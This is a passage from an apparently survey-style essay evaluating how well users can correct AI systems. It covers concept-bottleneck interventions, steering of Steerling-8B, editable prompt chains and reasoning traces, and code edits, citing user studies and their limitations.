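With the fallible expert, one correction made the bottleneck model perform as well as the ordinary network, and further corrections made it worse. An expert who is right 80% of the time improves a concept that the model gets right half the time, but makes one that the model gets right 95% of the time less accurate. The first correction went to the concept most likely to change the answer, and later ones probably overwrote more values that were already right.

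The language model was also about 80% accurate, but its corrections didn't help. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped its answers about knees with the expert's, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's no longer did. A corrector's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong.

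People can correct only the concepts on the model's list. In another version of the test, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that wasn't on the list. When every listed concept was set to its true value, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

### Real people and concepts

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) replaced the simulated expert with people's judgements. They asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each, using 28 features such as wing colour and beak shape. Participants could divide their confidence among several options for each feature. The researchers then entered these judgements into trained models as corrections.

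Some of the judgements turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse. Participants tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones, perhaps to save effort. Some features couldn't be determined, for instance when the bird's tail was out of sight. Training the models on uncertain labels recovered only part of the lost benefit. Software chose which features to correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people can find the wrong ones. About half of the photographs were ones the models tended to get wrong, which made the task harder than usual.

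In a later study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people chose their own corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each saw ten pictures of skin conditions. For each picture, a bottleneck model suggested whether the condition was malignant and listed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider. Moving a slider immediately updated the suggestion.

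Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes. Of these, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 changed the model's suggestion. The participants who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the pictures correctly and the others 78.0%, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group. The slider changes often improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's suggestion, so the third condition failed more clearly than the second.

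The researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who had sliders, 23 used them, and 29 of their 243 changes altered the suggested move. In both studies, people made many changes to see how the model would react, so a low rate of altered suggestions doesn't mean most attempted corrections failed.

Half of the blackjack players were given a model that the researchers had weakened by training it on cards of a different design. Among those with this model and a plain set of sliders, people who made changes chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who made none. With the accurate model, people who made changes did worse than those who made none (83.8% compared with 86.6%). Across all groups, using the sliders did not significantly improve play. Players chose whether to use the sliders, so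 those who did may also have differed in skill from those who didn't. Players who could see the concepts but not change them did better than those who saw only the suggested move (*p* = 0.042).

Corrections may work better when the user is the authority on the right value. Users are rarely wrong about their own interests, for example, though they can be wrong about a skin lesion. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study of a document recommender in which people edited the concepts describing what they wanted, and accuracy improved by 20–47%.

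### Steering Steerling-8B

To steer Steerling-8B, the software adds a concept's embedding to the hidden states before they reach the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues first scale the embedding *K* to length 1, giving a direction *e*, and then change the hidden state at every blank position:

*h* ← *h* + γ · *e*, with γ = τ / maxᵧ(*e* · *W*(*y*)).

They repeat this at every layer from a chosen one onward. The maximum is the most that *e* can directly raise any token's logit. If it is 0.5 and the target τ is 10, the strength γ is 20. Without this adjustment, the same strength would affect some concepts much more than others.

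To suppress a concept, the software pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the logits of only the tokens that the concept promotes. In an earlier attempt, the researchers subtracted the concept's whole effect, which also raised the logits of every token that the concept had been lowering. As a result, suppressing a concept about publishing promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

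They tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and another language model, Mistral-Small, gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, 2 / (1/concept + 1/fluency), which is low if either average is low.

| Version and method | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
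|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than putting its name and description in the prompt, but produced much less fluent text. Mid-training, which included practice in responding to steering, narrowed this gap in fluency. The researchers didn't repeat the prompting test afterwards, so it is unclear whether steered text became as fluent as prompted text. The models tested before and after mid-training were both base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so an ordinary request would probably work better with the instruction-following version.

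The combined score also overstates how well steering works, because it is calculated from averages across texts. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, and another scores the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is the combined score, although neither text is good. When the researchers combined the scores for each text before averaging, the result after mid-training was 0.96 instead of 1.15.

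An earlier test by the same company, reported in Nguyen (2026), *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, had a more favourable result. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered fluency from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that steering "does not seriously trade one for the other". That test didn't compare steering with prompting, which gave far more fluent text in the later test.

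Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to correcting a mistake. For prompts that invite harmful answers, the company either suppressed the concepts involved or copied in the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The test used only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the same edits would make the model refuse harmless requests, which would violate the fourth condition.

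No users took part in these steering tests. The researchers picked the concepts, and in the two scored tests a language model judged the text. Adding a random concept to a neutral prompt also doesn't test correction, because there is no error to find or right value to identify. The results show only whether the model responds and how much fluency it loses. In image generators, about three in four edits to the best bottleneck model failed.

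### Editing a chain of prompts

Before reasoning models existed, *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) split a task into several calls to a language model and let people edit the text passed between calls. One task was to turn blunt comments on someone's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions. The first call listed the problems, the second suggested remedies for each, and the third wrote the paragraph from both lists. If a user deletes a remedy, the third call never receives it. The output therefore depends more closely on the edited step than it does when a user edits a reasoning trace, although the model could still generate the same remedy again.

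Twenty employees of a large software company each did one of two tasks twice, once with a chain and once with a plain text box connected to the same model. One of the tasks was to make English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's result 85% and 80% of the time. Participants also felt more in control with the chain (6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5), and it didn't take them significantly longer.

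People repeated the previous prompt in the hope of a better result in 51% of runs with the text box and 36% with the chain. When they edited, they refined the model's text 41% of the time with the text box and 77% with the chain. But the chain also divided the task into parts that the model could handle more easily, so the editing may have contributed little to the better results. A third group with a chain that nobody could edit would have separated the two effects.

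### Editing a reasoning trace

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into a tree of topics. Users of the prototype, Hippo, could add, change or delete any part of the tree, and the software paused to show them questions about preferences or circumstances that the model had assumed. The model then wrote a new answer from the original question and the edited reasoning, which replaced its own.

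Sixteen people each worked through one everyday dilemma with Hippo and one with a plain trace, which they could also edit. One such dilemma was whether to confront a friend who keeps taking their food. People felt more in control with Hippo (5.75 versus 4.19 out of 7) and more confident about their decision (6.06 versus 5.06), but they were not significantly more satisfied with the answer. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study measured only people's impressions.

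Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but participants rarely changed anything else without prompting. With the plain trace, only four people added their own experiences or opinions. One participant said they knew they could edit it but didn't know where to start. Hippo's questions showed users where to edit and asked only about things they knew. One participant wrote that their friend tended to gaslight people, and the new answer included advice on what to do if the friend did so.

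Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, measured accuracy. Their system shows each step of a trace as a box in a diagram. Users can flag a step as wrong, prune it together with everything that follows from it, or graft on a step of their own, from which the model continues. The study had 24 participants with backgrounds in computing or related fields and used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. These are the percentages of correct answers:

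| Method | School mathematics | Factual yes-or-no questions | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.0 |
| Trace that people could accept or regenerate | 74.8 | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Trace that people could edit | 91.7 | 94.1 | 92.0 |

The gains are large, but they may come mainly from the participants' own ability. In the paper's example, the model has to count the legs on a farm after a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. The model correctly reaches 98, then adds two for the farmer. A user removed that last step, which left 98 as the answer with no further work from the model. Anyone who can see that the farmer's legs shouldn't count can also see the correct answer in the step before. People with a background in computing can solve most school mathematics problems themselves, and the study had no group that worked without the model.

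Pather and colleagues don't report how many problems each person solved or whether the differences are statistically significant. They acknowledge that the method depends on users noticing errors, and that users may steer the model toward a wrong answer they already believe.

### Why an edited trace may leave the answer unchanged

A correct edit to a trace can leave a wrong answer unchanged because the model still has the question in its input and may work out the answer again from there, as models often do on easy problems. The prompt may also still contain whatever misled the model. For example, if the prompt says that a professor favours one option, deleting the trace's argument for that option leaves the professor's opinion in the prompt, and the model may write a similar argument again.

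Later lines can also contain the old mistake. If a user changes "four times 2 is 6" to "four times 2 is 8" but leaves "so the price is 6 euros" below it, the two lines contradict each other, and the model's answer could follow either one. Vis-CoT's pruning prevents this by removing everything that follows from the faulty step. In Hippo, users have to find and change the other lines themselves. Where a chat product shows only a summary of the reasoning, users can't edit the trace.

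If a user changes a correct step to a wrong one, the model should ideally detect the mistake and keep the right answer. But a model that can do this can also ignore edits that fix real mistakes.

### Editing a program

When the intermediate steps are a program, a user can change the output by editing any line it depends on. If the model has written `12 * 2` for the pens and a user changes it to `12 / 3 * 2`, the interpreter returns 8, whatever answer the model would have given. The edit affects only later lines that use the result, so a user can work out the side effects in advance. The interpreter doesn't check whether the new formula is right, so a wrong edit can produce a wrong answer.

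Changing a line of a program gives people less control over the output when that line calls a neural network. Changing `find("kid")` to `find("child")` changes the request to the object detector, but the detector may still miss one of the two children in the image. A user who can see both could overwrite the count with 2 instead. In systems that draw pictures from planned boxes, anyone can move a box, but the image generator may not put the object there.

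People need to be able to read code to edit it. Someone who can't program may be able to change a 3 to a 4 but not add a missing condition. The closest evidence about users comes from a study by Wu and colleagues, whose participants could also rearrange the chain of calls in a diagram. Fifteen of the 20 participants suggested a change, and 11 got one of their changes to work. All 20 worked at a software company, and half had some experience writing prompts, so other people might find it harder.

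### Asking again in plain words

A user can also reply "check the multiplication" or "that seems too cheap". This requires less knowledge than editing a step, because the user doesn't need to know the right value or, for the second reply, which step is wrong. But the user has less control over whether the third and fourth conditions are met, because the model may repeat its mistake or rewrite parts of the answer that were right.

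Few of these studies compare changing a step with rewording the prompt. *AI Chains* comes closest. People got worse results with its text box than with the chain, even though they could reword their request as often as they liked. But the model was a version of Google's LaMDA without dialogue training, and participants struggled to get it to do two things at once. Current chatbots follow such requests much better, so the chain's advantage may be smaller today. For Steerling-8B, describing the concept in the prompt balanced concept and fluency better than steering did before mid-training.

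The studies of trace editing did not compare it with ordinary prompting, where any chatbot user can tell the model what is wrong with its answer. Pather and colleagues' control group could regenerate an answer but could not give the model this feedback. Pang and colleagues compared two editable displays and asked about ordinary prompting only in interviews, where opinions were divided.

The steps can also show users what to ask for when they reword a request. Gupta and Kembhavi got more photo edits right when they used VisProg's steps to revise their instructions. They didn't have to change any code, but they had built the system and knew what its modules could do.

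A fair test would compare three groups on the same problems, all of which the model had answered wrongly. One group would edit the model's steps, another would see the steps but reply in plain words, and the third would solve the problems without the model. The third group matters because someone who knows the right value for every step may not need the model's answer.
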